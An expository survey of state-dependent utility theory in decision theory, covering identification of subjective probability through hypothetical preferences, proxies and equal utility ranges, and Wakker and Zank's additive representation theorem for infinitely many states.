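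Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, built a theory on this idea. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, restates the main part of their theorem. There are finitely many states, and the outcome in each state is a lottery over prizes. Besides her actual preference over acts, the person has a hypothetical preference, which she would have if the states had given probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, all positive. Both preferences are continuous weak orders and satisfy the independence axiom, so that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportions never reverses the preference between them. The actual preference is not complete indifference. Under these assumptions, there are probabilities pⱼ and utilities Uⱼ, linear in the lotteries, such that

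Σ pⱼUⱼ represents the actual preference and Σ qⱼUⱼ represents the hypothetical one,

exactly when the two preferences agree within each state that matters to her actual choices. Agreeing within a state means ranking the lotteries she could receive there in the same way. The theorem determines the ratio between the probabilities of any two states that matter to her actual choices.

The hypothetical preference also helps with events that do not affect actual choices. If a person ignores her winnings in some state, but would care about them if she thought the state had positive probability, she must give it probability zero. If she would ignore them even then, they do not matter to her in that state and its probability remains undetermined, as with Baccelli's political expert.

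When outcomes are money instead of lotteries, requiring hypothetical and actual preferences to agree within each state is too weak to recover beliefs. For example, someone might rank acts that pay x, y and z in three states by x + y + z under the hypothetical probabilities and by x + y + eᶻ in actual choices. She prefers more money to less in every state in both cases, yet no change in probabilities could turn z into eᶻ. This cannot happen with lotteries, because utility is linear in them. Wakker therefore replaces agreement within each state with a stronger condition, cardinal consistency.

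Let (x; a) be an act that pays a in state j and whatever x specifies in the other states. Suppose that, under the hypothetical preference, (x; a) is at most as good as (y; b), while (x; c) is at least as good as (y; d). Then the advantage of c over d in state j is at least as great as that of a over b. Cardinal consistency requires her actual choices to agree with this comparison, so if (v; a) is at least as good as (w; b) under her actual preference, then (v; c) must be at least as good as (w; d).

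Wakker's theorem assumes that at least three states matter to her actual choices and that the outcomes in each state form a connected space, as amounts of money do. There are then probabilities pⱼ and continuous utilities Uⱼ that represent both preferences in the way described if and only if both preferences are continuous weak orders that satisfy the sure-thing principle and the actual preference is cardinally consistent with the hypothetical one. The ratios between the probabilities of the states that matter are again unique. If only two states matter, the theorem also needs an axiom called the Thomsen condition, much as Debreu's theorem needs an extra condition in that case.

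One worry is that nobody ever makes the hypothetical choices. The policyholder has to imagine a different belief, keep her tastes fixed, and report correctly what she would do. If she is told to assume a probability of 1/2 but her own belief leads her to imagine 0.4 instead, she will offer 4 rather than 6, and the observer will infer that her actual belief is 1/3. Tsakas considers data of this kind cumbersome to collect. Wakker replies that the observer does not need to know the whole hypothetical preference, since a single hypothetical indifference can fix the ratio between the probabilities of two states. But the inference then depends heavily on one answer.

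### Lotteries over prizes and states

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) uses a larger set of hypothetical choices. Each state has its own finite set of available prizes, and an act assigns to each state a lottery over the prizes available there. No act has to deliver a prize in a state where that prize is impossible, so Savage's omelet problem does not arise. The person also ranks prize-state lotteries, which give known probabilities to pairs such as "watching the game in the stadium, in the rain".

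In the example, a football fan must decide between going to an open stadium and watching on television. If the forecast gives a 15 percent chance of rain, he is choosing between two prize-state lotteries. One gives him the stadium with a 15 percent chance of rain and an 85 percent chance of sun, and the other gives him television with the same chances. He can easily say in advance which he would prefer. But the theory also requires him to compare lotteries with different chances of rain and, in the extreme case, to say whether he would rather be in the stadium on a rainy day or at home on a sunny day.

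The theorem assumes that both preferences are weak orders that satisfy independence and continuity, and that the person is not indifferent between all acts. A consistency axiom connects the two preferences. It applies to any two prize-state lotteries that give every state a positive probability and differ only in one state, s. Dividing each prize's probability in a state by that state's total probability converts each lottery into an act. If the person strictly prefers one of these acts, she must strictly prefer the corresponding lottery. The converse must also hold unless s is null, which in this theory means that she is indifferent to what acts yield in s but not to what prize-state lotteries yield there.

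Under these axioms there are a utility u(s, x) and a probability p such that expected u ranks the prize-state lotteries and Σ p(s)u(s, f(s)) ranks the acts. The proof extracts p as follows:

- The preference over acts gives a function w(s, x) for each state, which combines probability and utility. The preference over prize-state lotteries gives u(s, x) directly, because the probabilities there are known.
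- Within a state that is not null, both preferences rank lotteries over prizes in the same way. The two functions therefore differ only in zero and unit: w(s, x) = c(s)u(s, x) + d(s) for some positive c(s).
- The number c(s) shows how heavily the person weights state s when she chooses acts. Setting c(s) to zero for null states and dividing each c(s) by their sum gives p(s).

This utility has the same zero and unit in every state. It therefore also determines whether the policyholder would rather be healthy with 6 than ill with 9, which we cannot infer from her choices among insurance policies.

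The probability is unique if, in every state, the person strictly prefers some prize to another. Otherwise, only the probability conditional on the set of states where she has such a preference is unique. Karni and Schmeidler give an example with two states, in one of which both prizes are equally good. That state can have any probability from 0 up to but not including 1 without changing her preferences over acts. The version published 36 years later, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), makes the axioms necessary as well as sufficient and has the same limit on uniqueness.

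Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the currency example, proved a similar theorem in the same 1990 article. In their hypothetical acts, an auxiliary experiment with known probabilities, such as drawing a ticket from an urn, determines both the prize and the state of nature. No prize needs to have the same value in every state, but the person must imagine that a draw from an urn could determine the exchange rate. In 1973, Peter Fishburn had taken a less artificial approach, in which people compare acts conditional on different events. Karni and Schmeidler object that he had to rule out any pair of disjoint events where every outcome under one is better than every outcome under the other. Such pairs arise naturally in life insurance, since a person may prefer any outcome in which she survives to any in which she dies.

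Karni and Schmeidler point out that people often choose between different probabilities of the same state. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probability distribution of her lifespan. They grant that it is hard to imagine anyone choosing between rain in the stadium and sunshine at home, but add that critics had found Savage's constant acts equally hard to imagine. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a more practical case. A government that can afford to introduce a policy in only one city must compare populations with different distributions of health or need, and a complete ranking of such cases separates utility from belief.

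These examples show that such comparisons make sense, but they do not easily provide the data the theorem requires. To use the traveller's decision, an observer must know how likely she thinks a fatal accident is by air and by road. That is another subjective belief, which he would have to learn some other way. In the government's case, reliable statistics on both cities could supply the probabilities.

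### Equal ranges of utility

One can avoid hypothetical choices by assuming that the best outcome is equally good in every state, and the worst outcome equally bad. Karni (1993), in *Subjective expected utility theory with state-dependent preferences*, reformulates Savage's axioms using, for each state, a mapping from the set of outcomes onto itself. The theorem gives a state-dependent utility and a unique probability without atoms, so one can always split an event of positive probability into less probable parts.

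If the policyholder has her original utilities, x in health and 6√x in illness, such a mapping matches an amount x in health with (x/6)² in illness. When amounts run from 0 to 36, the mapping takes the whole range onto itself, and an observer who treats matched amounts as equally good finds her true belief of 1/4. If amounts run up to 100, however, 100 in health matches about 278 in illness, which is outside the range. An observer who still assumes that the best outcomes are equally good will match 100 with 100 and infer a probability of 1/6.

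Mr. Smith is a harder case because he would enjoy everything half as much without his wife. For any range of prizes starting at 0, assuming that his utility has the same range whether or not she survives gives her a 2/3 chance of survival, the same wrong answer as Savage's method. This approach requires less information from Mr. Smith than hypothetical choices do, but it assumes away the drop in his enjoyment if she dies.

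Tsakas describes two methods from 1999 that make other assumptions. The first, found in articles by Karni and by Jaffray and Karni, assumes that the utility of being in a state is bounded. Its estimate approaches the true belief as the stakes of the bets grow without limit, so it requires either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. The second, also due to Jaffray and Karni, treats state dependence as the effect of hidden payments, such as a second insurance policy, and elicits those payments before beliefs. This second method does not help if the person simply cares which state occurs.

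Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, extends the idea of equal ranges to people who are unsure of their beliefs and tastes. Someone buying health insurance may have no precise probability for a serious illness, and may also be unable to say what money would be worth to her in such an unfamiliar condition. In Hill's model a set C of probabilities describes her beliefs and a set υ(s) of utility functions describes her tastes in each state. She judges an act cautiously, using the least favourable member of each set:

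V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · (min over u in υ(s) of u(f(s))).

Hill assumes finitely many states, and his outcomes are lotteries over a compact set of prizes, such as all amounts from 0 to 100. He takes one act that yields the best outcome in every state and another that yields the worst. He treats mixtures of the two as "essentially constant", meaning that each has the same precise utility in every state, and uses them in place of Savage's constant acts.

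The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and the existence of some strict preference, along with three other axioms. The ranking of two outcomes in a state must not depend on what the act yields in other states. If two acts are each at least as good as a corresponding essentially constant act, mixing the two acts must be at least as good as mixing the essentially constant ones. If two acts yield a mixture of the best and the worst outcomes in every state, mixing both with the same essentially constant act must not change the preference between them. These conditions hold exactly when the representation exists with suitable closed, convex sets. The set C is then unique, and the smallest suitable υ is unique apart from a common zero and unit.

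If C contains a single probability, assuming equal ranges is as arbitrary here as in Karni's theorem, and Mr. Smith's preferences satisfy all the axioms. If C contains several, the last axiom can expose a false assumption. When the supposedly constant act is better in one state than in another, mixing it into two acts can change which probability is least favourable for each, and so can reverse the preference between them. Caution about beliefs then works rather like influence over the state, because it visibly changes behaviour where utilities are equal. However, Tsakas notes that only some models outside expected utility solve the identification problem, which persists in others.

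### A proxy for the state

Tsakas still uses ordinary bets but places them on a different question. His example is a woman whose husband has been paralysed by a disease, and who values money more if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both states, her indifference would mean she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery.

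Now suppose that the husband joins a clinical trial in which he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Nobody tells him or his wife which he receives, or even tells him that he is in a trial. The treatment can serve as a proxy for his recovery if it meets four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in which treatment he received.
- Some event leaves her belief about his recovery as it was before the trial came up. Here that event is the placebo.
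- Her probabilities for the treatments agree with the objective ones, in this case 50 percent each.
- Her probabilities for the treatments, given each state of his health, are linearly independent. With two states this only means that they differ, so she must think that the drug has some effect.

Tsakas considers an agent who gives positive probability to each of finitely many states, and proves that, when the first three conditions hold, one can identify her belief uniquely if and only if the fourth also holds.

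The observer asks her how likely it is that her husband received the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. The observer pays her for an accurate first answer only if her husband recovers, and for an accurate second answer only if he does not. All the payments for a given question are therefore made in the same state of his health. Money may be worth more to her in one state than in the other, but this scales all the payments for that question equally and gives her no reason to change her answer.

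Suppose that she answers 80 percent and 40 percent. Let r be her probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. Since the overall chance of the drug is 50 percent,

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50,

and therefore r = 0.25. The probability that he recovers and had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.50 probability of the placebo gives 0.10, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug. So she thinks he has a 10 percent chance, not 90. Together with her indifference about the insurance, this implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. An ordinary scoring rule, which pays her directly for an accurate forecast of his recovery, would lead her to report 90 percent, because she would favour payments in the state where she values money.

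The first three conditions are assumptions that ordinary choices cannot confirm. For example, the wife might care about the treatment itself if the drug had side effects, and a placebo might raise her husband's chances of recovery if he knew about the trial. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. Here the observer can look for a better proxy, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. He could also construct one by giving the wife a prediction that is either a medical expert's or random noise, without telling her which. The proxy is then the source of the prediction.

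This flexibility is an advantage over hypothetical tastes and equal ranges, but a weak proxy makes the result sensitive to small errors. If the wife thinks the drug barely works, she might answer 52 percent and 49 percent, which would put her belief about recovery without it at 32 percent. If her second answer were one point lower, that figure would be 48 percent. Small mistakes in her answers matter much less when she thinks the drug makes a large difference.

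Tsakas also gives axioms under which ordinary choices over the combined states have a representation that fits the proxy, with a unique probability. If choices violate these axioms, the observer can reject the proxy. If choices satisfy them, the observer still has to assume that the unique probability is what the person believes.

### Safe and risky choices at different levels of wealth

One might hope to avoid such assumptions by observing how a person's choices between a safe option and a risky one change with her wealth. When the probabilities are known, these choices can reveal a lot. For example, the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large.

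Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, which first appeared in December 2024, asks what follows if the probabilities are the person's own and her utility may depend on the state. There are two states. The safe option pays nothing, and the risky one gains α in state 1 and loses β in state 0. Utility increases with money in each state, and the person is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Suppose that she prefers the safe option at every wealth in some set. We can conclude that she would also prefer it to a second risky option, with gain α′ and loss β′, at all those levels exactly when

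β′ ≥ β and α′/β′ ≤ α/β.

The second option must risk at least as large a loss and offer no more gain per dollar lost. Someone who refuses to risk 100 dollars for 110 must therefore refuse to risk 1,000 for 1,000, but may risk 1,000 for 1,200. She may also risk 50 for 55, since the possible loss is smaller. With more than two states, the same conditions apply to every pair consisting of one state where the option gains and one where it loses.

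If the second option does not meet these conditions, Whitmeyer finds a belief and a utility for which a person strictly prefers the second option to the safe one throughout some interval of wealth, yet never strictly prefers the first risky option. This utility does not even depend on the state. Rabin's extreme conclusions therefore no longer follow when the observer does not know the probabilities.

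The refusals also don't reveal what she believes. A person who thinks that state 1 has probability 0.9 will refuse to risk 100 to win 110 in state 1, whatever her wealth, if money is worth a tenth as much to her in that state, since 0.9 × 0.1 × 110 = 9.9 is less than 0.1 × 100 = 10. Someone for whom money always has the same value, but who thinks that state 1 has probability 0.4, will refuse too. More choices at more levels of wealth would rule out some combinations of belief and taste, but would never determine the belief if utility may depend on the state. For an observer who wants to know the belief itself, Whitmeyer recommends a proxy of the kind Tsakas describes.

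## Infinitely many states: the additive theorem of 1999

Debreu's theorem represents preferences by a sum of functions, one for each state. This can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a state is a number s between 0 and 1 that measures how severe next winter will be, and a householder sees no chance that the severity will equal any particular number exactly. Each state is then null for her, so Debreu's functions would all be constant and, however they were added, the total would be the same for every act. Her choices depend instead on events such as "s is above 0.6", which contain infinitely many states.

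Let her rank acts by

V(f) = ∫₀¹ [f(s) + s·f(s)³] ds,

where f(s) is her gain or loss, in thousands of dollars, if the severity is s. Small sums matter about equally to her in any winter, while large gains and losses matter more the more severe the winter is. (The formula makes for easy arithmetic rather than a realistic householder.) A payment of 1 in every state has the value 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, of which 0.625 comes from the milder half of the possible winters and 0.875 from the more severe half.

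This V is an integral with respect to a measure, which is a rule that gives every event a weight. Here the weight of an interval is its length. In Savage's theorem the measure is the person's probability, but the householder's choices, like the policyholder's, do not determine a probability. They are consistent with equal likelihood and the utility x + s·x³, but also with a probability density of (1 + 2s)/2, which makes severe winters more likely, and the utility 2(x + s·x³)/(1 + 2s).

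Wakker and Zank wanted a counterpart of Debreu's undivided functions Vⱼ for infinitely many states, but no formula for it existed. They could not write it as an integral without a probability, or as a sum over states when every state is null. They note that theorists routinely extend most representation theorems from finitely to infinitely many dimensions, but that nobody had yet extended Debreu's.

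### What earlier work assumed

Birgit Grodal and Jean-François Mertens came closest, in 1976. By Wakker and Zank's account, they did not separate probability from utility, but they took a countably additive measure on the state space as given. They also required preferences to be absolutely continuous with respect to it, which means roughly that an event of measure zero must not matter to the person. This meant they could still write their functional as an integral.

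Length would work as the given measure for the householder. But it would no longer work if she thought there was a 10 percent chance that s would be exactly 0, because the winter might not arrive. The event s = 0 would then matter to her even though it has length zero. Whoever supplies the measure must therefore already know something about the person's preferences, namely which events she ignores.

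The statistician Herman Rubin needed no such measure in his 1987 axioms, but he used other information. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) describes his system, which starts from a choice function instead of a preference. From any set of actions, the person selects some, and she may randomise among them with something like a roulette wheel. Five axioms concern her choices when she knows the state. For example, removing options she would not have chosen must not change her choice, and if chance decides which of several problems she will face, she should solve each as if it were the only one. These axioms give a utility for every state. With a sixth axiom, equivalent to the sure-thing principle, her utility when she does not know the state is a finitely additive integral of the utilities for each state.

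The weights in this integral need not form a probability. Rubin compared a person who does not know the state to a group making a joint decision, with each possible state as a member. If the utility scales of different people cannot be compared, neither can those of different states, and a state's weight cannot be separated from the unit of utility in that state. The two are also inseparable in Debreu's theorem. But Rubin's method requires the person to say what she would choose if she knew the state, even for states that are null for her. Some critics also objected that a roulette wheel already presupposes probabilities. One reply is to count the randomised choices as further actions, although Wechsler points out that carrying them out would still require the wheel.

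A third approach comes from Vind and Grodal's *Additive Utility Functions and Other Special Functions in Economic Theory* (1990), which Karl Vind later developed into the book *Independence, additivity, uncertainty* (2002). This approach starts from functions on a general set and an independence condition, and derives an additive representation, then integrals. Wakker and Zank's functional is additive in the same sense. The main difference is that Vind's need not be monotonic, so an act that pays more in every state may have a lower value. He also restricted the available acts more tightly.

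### The theorem for simple acts

Wakker and Zank begin with simple acts. On a fixed partition of S into events A₁, …, Aₙ, such an act is a list of amounts x₁, …, xₙ, as in the finite case, so most of the argument for these acts follows from Debreu's theorem.

Their Proposition 3 assumes that there are no atoms, an atom being an event that is not null but that nobody can split into two parts that are both not null. Preference over simple acts must be a strictly monotonic weak order that satisfies the sure-thing principle. It must also be simple-continuous, which means that on each finite partition it is continuous in Debreu's sense. Then every event A has a continuous function V_A of the amount received there, strictly increasing if A is not null and constant if it is, such that

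V(f) = V_A₁(x₁) + … + V_Aₙ(xₙ)

represents preference over all simple acts.

The householder's function for an event A is V_A(x) = x·(length of A) + x³·∫_A s ds. It equals x/2 + x³/8 for the milder half of winters and x/2 + 3x³/8 for the more severe half.

Debreu's theorem already provides such functions for any one partition with at least three non-null events. But the same event belongs to many partitions, and each might give it a different function. Suppose one partition divides the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/4 and 1/2, and another divides it at 1/2 and 3/4. Either partition can describe an act that pays x above 1/2 and nothing below. Under the first, the act's value comes from a single function for the interval from 1/2 to 1, while under the second it is the sum of two functions, one for each half of that interval.

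To compare them, Wakker and Zank overlay the two partitions, which here gives four quarters, and apply Debreu's theorem to the result. Adding the functions for the quarters gives an additive representation on each of the original partitions. Debreu's functions are unique apart from a common unit and a zero for each event, so all the representations must agree once V_A(0) = 0 for every event and V = 1 for a sure payment of 1. (With this unit, all the householder's values would be two thirds of those given here.) Her function is x/4 + 5x³/32 for the third quarter and x/4 + 7x³/32 for the fourth, and these do add up to x/2 + 3x³/8.

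Each event therefore has the same function in every partition that contains it. Any two simple acts are constant on each piece of some common partition, so the sum ranks them correctly.

### An act that always pays and is worth less than nothing

Most acts are not simple. For example, the act f(s) = s, which pays a little more for every increase in severity, takes infinitely many values. Proposition 3 does not cover this act, and Wakker and Zank's Example 4 shows that extending strict monotonicity and the sure-thing principle to all acts is not enough to determine its place in the preference ordering.

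In the example, the states are again the numbers from 0 to 1, and V is the expected payment under equal likelihood for simple acts. But for the act f(s) = s + 1, V(f) is defined to be −1. This is consistent with the values of simple acts, because no sum of multiples of simple acts equals s + 1. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result on extending linear functions, then extends V to a linear function on all acts, meaning that V(g + h) = V(g) + V(h) and V(c·g) = c·V(g) for all acts g and h and any number c.

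Both axioms follow from linearity. If two acts pay the same on some event, changing that common payment adds the same number to both values, so the sure-thing principle holds. Raising a constant payment from y to x on an event adds x − y times the event's length, so strict monotonicity holds too. Yet this person ranks the act s + 1, which pays between 1 and 2 in every state, below receiving nothing. Strict monotonicity does not prevent this because it only compares acts that differ by a constant on some event, and s + 1 and 0 do not differ by a constant on any event of positive length.

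Another version of the example concerns a family of sawtooth acts, which rise from 0 at a steady rate within each of several intervals and then drop back to 0. On these acts V can be an expected payment under some quite different probability. With two intervals, for instance, a person could care equally about both when she compares simple acts but ignore the second whenever she compares sawtooth acts. (Wakker and Zank allow any continuous utility here, not necessarily an increasing one. But a nonlinear utility would in general make V nonlinear on the sawtooth acts, and their extension by Hahn–Banach would then not work.)

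These preferences are bizarre, and Wakker and Zank see little empirical interest in them when outcomes are money. The preferences lack any connection between an act and the simple acts that resemble it. Rounding s + 1 down to the nearest hundredth gives a simple act that always differs from it by less than 0.01 and has a value of almost 1.5, yet the original act has the value −1.

Supnorm continuity connects the rounded acts to s + 1. The supnorm distance between two acts is the largest gap between their payments in any state (strictly, the least upper bound of the gaps). Preference is supnorm-continuous if, for every act f, whenever a sequence of acts at least as good as f converges in this distance, its limit is also at least as good as f, and the same holds for "at most as good". The rounded acts are all better than 0 and converge to s + 1, so s + 1 is at least as good as 0.

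Continuity in the product topology is more familiar but would be too strong a requirement, because being close to an act in that topology restricts the payments in only finitely many states. For example, an act that pays 0 in a million chosen states and 1 in all the others would count as close to the zero act, but the householder values it at 1.5 because those million states have total length zero.

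### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 11 of Wakker and Zank's paper, applies to any state space with an algebra of events and no atoms. The acts are all the bounded measurable functions from states to real numbers. A preference over them satisfies four conditions:

1. it is a weak order,
2. it is strictly monotonic,
3. it is supnorm-continuous,
4. it satisfies the sure-thing principle,

if and only if some functional V represents it with these three properties:

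- V is additive. For every event A there is a functional V_A, which depends only on what an act pays in A, such that V(f) = V_A₁(f) + … + V_Aₙ(f) for every finite partition of the states into events A₁, …, Aₙ.
- V is supnorm-continuous.
- For a constant payment x, V_A(x) is either constant or strictly increasing in x.

V and the preference are then also pointwise monotonic, meaning that an act that pays at least as much as another in every state is at least as good. This rules out Example 4. Each V_A(x) is also continuous in x.

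If V represents the preference, so does another additive functional W exactly when there are a positive number σ and a number τ_A for each event with

W_A = τ_A + σV_A for every event A,

where τ_A∪B = τ_A + τ_B whenever A and B are disjoint. As with finitely many states, there is one common unit. The separate zeros have become a finitely additive set function, which may take negative values. Suppose the householder enjoys snow, and the sight of it adds 10s to her utility whatever she is paid. Then τ_A is the integral of 10s over A, and every act gains the same 5 units, so her choices do not reveal it.

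Instead of assuming that there are no atoms, one can assume that there are three disjoint events that are not null. This version covers Debreu's theorem and the householder who sees a 10 percent chance of s = 0, an event that is an atom. Wakker and Zank kept the version without atoms as their main statement because it is closest to Savage. Berton, Doldi and Maggis (2024) use the version with three events in *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* and describe the result as an extension of Debreu's theory to infinite dimensions.

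The theorem does not imply countable additivity. As n grows, acts that pay 1 if s is below 1/n and 0 otherwise do not converge to the zero act in supnorm, because each still differs from it by 1 in some states. Supnorm continuity therefore does not force their values towards zero. A person who bets on which whole number will be drawn, with every number equally likely, can satisfy all four conditions.

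The members of S can also be, for example, moments in time or people. If they are moments in time, an act is a stream of income, and V generalises discounted utility by letting the value of money change with time in any way. If they are people, an act is a distribution of income, and V adds up utilities that may differ from person to person, even in an infinite population.

### From simple acts to all acts

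One direction of the proof is easy. If V is additive, the sure-thing principle follows by the same cancellation as with finitely many states, and the other three conditions follow directly from the properties of V.

The proof in the other direction starts from the four conditions and builds V. For acts on a fixed finite partition, supnorm distance is the largest difference between two lists of amounts, so supnorm continuity implies simple continuity. Proposition 3 then gives an additive V on simple acts. Because each V_A never decreases, a simple act that pays at least as much as another everywhere has at least as high a value.

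**Certainty equivalents.** The next step is to find, for each act f, a constant payment that is exactly as good. Since f is bounded, its payments all lie between a lower amount y and an upper amount x. After Example 4, even the seemingly obvious claim that x for sure is at least as good as f needs a proof. Rounding the payments of f up to multiples of 1/n, but never above x, gives a simple act, and x is at least as good as this act. As n grows, the rounded acts converge to f in supnorm, so x is at least as good as f. Rounding down shows in the same way that f is at least as good as y.

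Some constants are therefore at least as good as f, and some are at most as good. Both sets are closed, and together they cover the whole line. A line cannot be the union of two disjoint, nonempty closed sets, so some constant belongs to both and is as good as f. There is only one such constant, by strict monotonicity. Wakker and Zank define V(f) as the value of this constant.

For the householder, a constant payment of y has the value y + y³/2. An observer would find her indifferent between the act f(s) = s and a certain payment of about 0.595, or 595 dollars. The act's value is therefore 0.595 + 0.595³/2, or about 0.7. Integrating s + s⁴ from 0 to 1 gives the same value, 1/2 + 1/5.

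Defined this way, V represents preference over all acts. It inherits supnorm continuity from preference, because the acts whose value is at least a given number are those at least as good as some constant act. V is also pointwise monotone. Suppose f yields at least as much as g in every state. Rounding f up and g down gives two simple acts. The first yields at least as much as the second in every state, so its value is at least as high. As the rounding gets finer, these values converge to V(f) and V(g), so V(f) is at least V(g).

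It follows that the value of any act lies between the values of the simple acts just below and just above it. Rounding f(s) = s to multiples of 1/n gives the householder these bounds:

| Steps (n) | Value of the simple act below | Value of the simple act above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.297 | 1.141 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.788 |
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.709 |

With two steps, for example, the lower act pays nothing in the milder half of winters and 1/2 in the more severe half. Its value is 1/4 + 3/64. The upper act pays 1/2 in the milder half and 1 in the more severe half. With more steps, the bounds approach 0.7 from both sides.

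Calculus defines integrals in much the same way, and Wakker and Zank regard their functional as a natural generalisation of the integral. They compare it to the Lebesgue integral because the steps divide the range of payments, not the state space. If f is measurable, the states where it pays between 0.3 and 0.4 form an event, even if they are scattered across S. The state space therefore needs no notion of distance or order.

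The bounds would not always meet if preferences were only monotonic. Let s be the heating bill, and suppose someone's utility for a payment x is x, plus 1 if x covers the bill. For a constant payment between 0 and 1, the chance that it covers the bill grows smoothly with the payment, so on simple acts these preferences meet all the conditions of Proposition 3. Take the act f(s) = s, which pays exactly the bill. A simple act that never pays more than f falls short of the bill in almost every state and is worth at most 0.5. A simple act that never pays less than f always covers the bill and is worth at least 1.5. Monotonicity would allow f any value in between, but supnorm continuity rules such preferences out.

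**Additivity for all acts.** V is now defined for every act, but additivity has been shown only for simple ones. Let receiving 0 on any event have value zero, and let V_A(f) be the value of the act that pays f on A and 0 elsewhere. Given a finite partition, take simple acts that converge to f in supnorm. The value of each simple act is the sum of the contributions of the events in the partition. For each event A, replacing the simple acts' payments outside A with 0 gives acts that converge to the one that pays f on A and 0 elsewhere, so the contribution of A converges to V_A(f). Since there are finitely many events, the sum of the contributions converges to the sum of these limits, so V(f) is the sum of the V_A(f) over the partition. For the householder's act f(s) = s, the milder half contributes 0.131 and the more severe half 0.569.

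Since an additive V implies the sure-thing principle, the principle holds for all acts, although the proof used it only for simple ones. The same is true of strict monotonicity. This makes the theory easier to test, because an experimenter can offer people simple bets but can hardly offer an act with infinitely many outcomes. Only the continuity condition has to extend beyond simple acts.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2005), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, point out that the theorem proves V exists for all bounded acts but gives an explicit formula only for simple ones. For any other act, V is a limit. The householder's integral gives the worth of a payment of 0.3 in state 0.3, whereas Theorem 11 gives only the worth of payments on events.

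The acts are bounded because an act with no upper limit on its payments has no simple act above it, so the enclosure fails. The value of such an act can still be finite. If the householder receives 1/√s when s is positive and nothing when s is 0, her integral is 4. Capping the payment at 10 gives a bounded act worth 3.75, and a cap of 100 gives one worth 3.975. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) turns this observation into a condition called truncation-continuity, which requires, in effect, that a high enough cap make as little difference as one likes. The paper extends expected utility to unbounded acts with finite values, and Wakker and Zank refer to the same technique for unbounded acts in their own setting.

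Some years after Savage published his theory, he and Peter Fishburn found that its axioms imply a bounded utility function, which Savage had not foreseen. Wakker attributes this to the requirement that the person rank every conceivable act, including those whose expected utility would be infinite. The householder's utility is unbounded, but she never has to rank such an act because every act on offer is bounded.

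### Savage's axioms without P4

Wakker and Zank describe their conditions as Savage's axiom system without P4. They keep P1 (weak order) and P2 (the sure-thing principle) unchanged. Strict monotonicity implies P3 and P5.

P7 also follows. It requires, roughly, that if f is at least as good as every outcome that g could yield, then f is at least as good as g. In Wakker and Zank's setting, none of those outcomes can exceed the certainty equivalent of f, so f is at least as good as g by pointwise monotonicity.

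The match is looser for P6, the axiom on dividing the states finely. Supnorm continuity and the absence of atoms replace it. In Savage's theory, any event of positive probability has parts of every smaller probability. Wakker and Zank require only that such an event can be split into two parts that both matter, and their version with three events doesn't require even that. This is enough because amounts of money vary continuously, whereas Savage allowed as few as two outcomes and so needed the states to be finely divisible.

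P4 is missing altogether, and the householder violates it. Offer her a prize if s is at most 0.6, or the same prize if s is above 0.6:

| Prize (thousands of dollars) | Value of betting on s ≤ 0.6 | Value of betting on s > 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 3.36 |

Like the policyholder, she switches her bet as the prize grows, so her bets cannot be used to rank events by likelihood, which is the first step in Savage's derivation of probability.

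In 1992, Machina and Schmeidler had made the opposite change to Savage's axioms, dropping the sure-thing principle and keeping P4 in a strengthened form. People who satisfy their axioms have definite probabilities but need not rank acts by expected utility. Wakker and Zank keep the additive form and give up the probabilities. Together, the two results show what each of Savage's two central axioms contributes. The sure-thing principle makes value a sum over events, and P4 allows one to read each term as probability times a common utility.

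### Outcomes other than money

The proof uses several properties of monetary payments. They have a natural order, they can be rounded, and the supnorm measures the distance between them in dollars. Wakker and Zank's Theorem 16 allows outcomes from any connected topological space, which is roughly one that is in a single piece. The outcomes can be baskets of goods in any quantities, for example, but not whole numbers of cars.

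Whether an act is bounded depends on the person's ranking of constant acts, not on numerical order. An act is bounded if some outcome is at least as good as everything it yields and some outcome is at least as bad. This can be stricter than the ordinary meaning of "bounded". If the possible outcomes are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and larger numbers are better, an act that comes arbitrarily close to 1 is not bounded, because no outcome is at least as good as everything it yields.

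Without a distance between outcomes, supnorm continuity has no meaning, so the theorem has to assume separately what the proof derived from it. Preference must still be a strictly monotonic weak order that satisfies the sure-thing principle, and it must also meet four further conditions:

- Simple continuity holds on every finite partition.
- Preference is pointwise monotonic: if f yields an outcome at least as good as that of g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
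- Every act has a certainty equivalent. There may be several, since two different baskets can be equally good.
- Simple acts are dense. If f is strictly better than h, some simple act lies strictly between them in preference and yields at least as good an outcome as h in every state. Another lies strictly between them and yields at most as good an outcome as f in every state.

The last condition replaces rounding by guaranteeing that every act has simple acts above and below it that are as close to it in value as one likes. The proof of additivity then works much as before. The person with the heating bill shows why the other three conditions are not enough. Her preferences can satisfy all three when 0.75 for certain is as good to her as an act that pays exactly the bill. She then strictly prefers that act to 0.5 for certain, which has a value of 1. But every simple act that never pays more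 than the bill is at most as good to her as 0.5 for certain, so no such act lies between the two.

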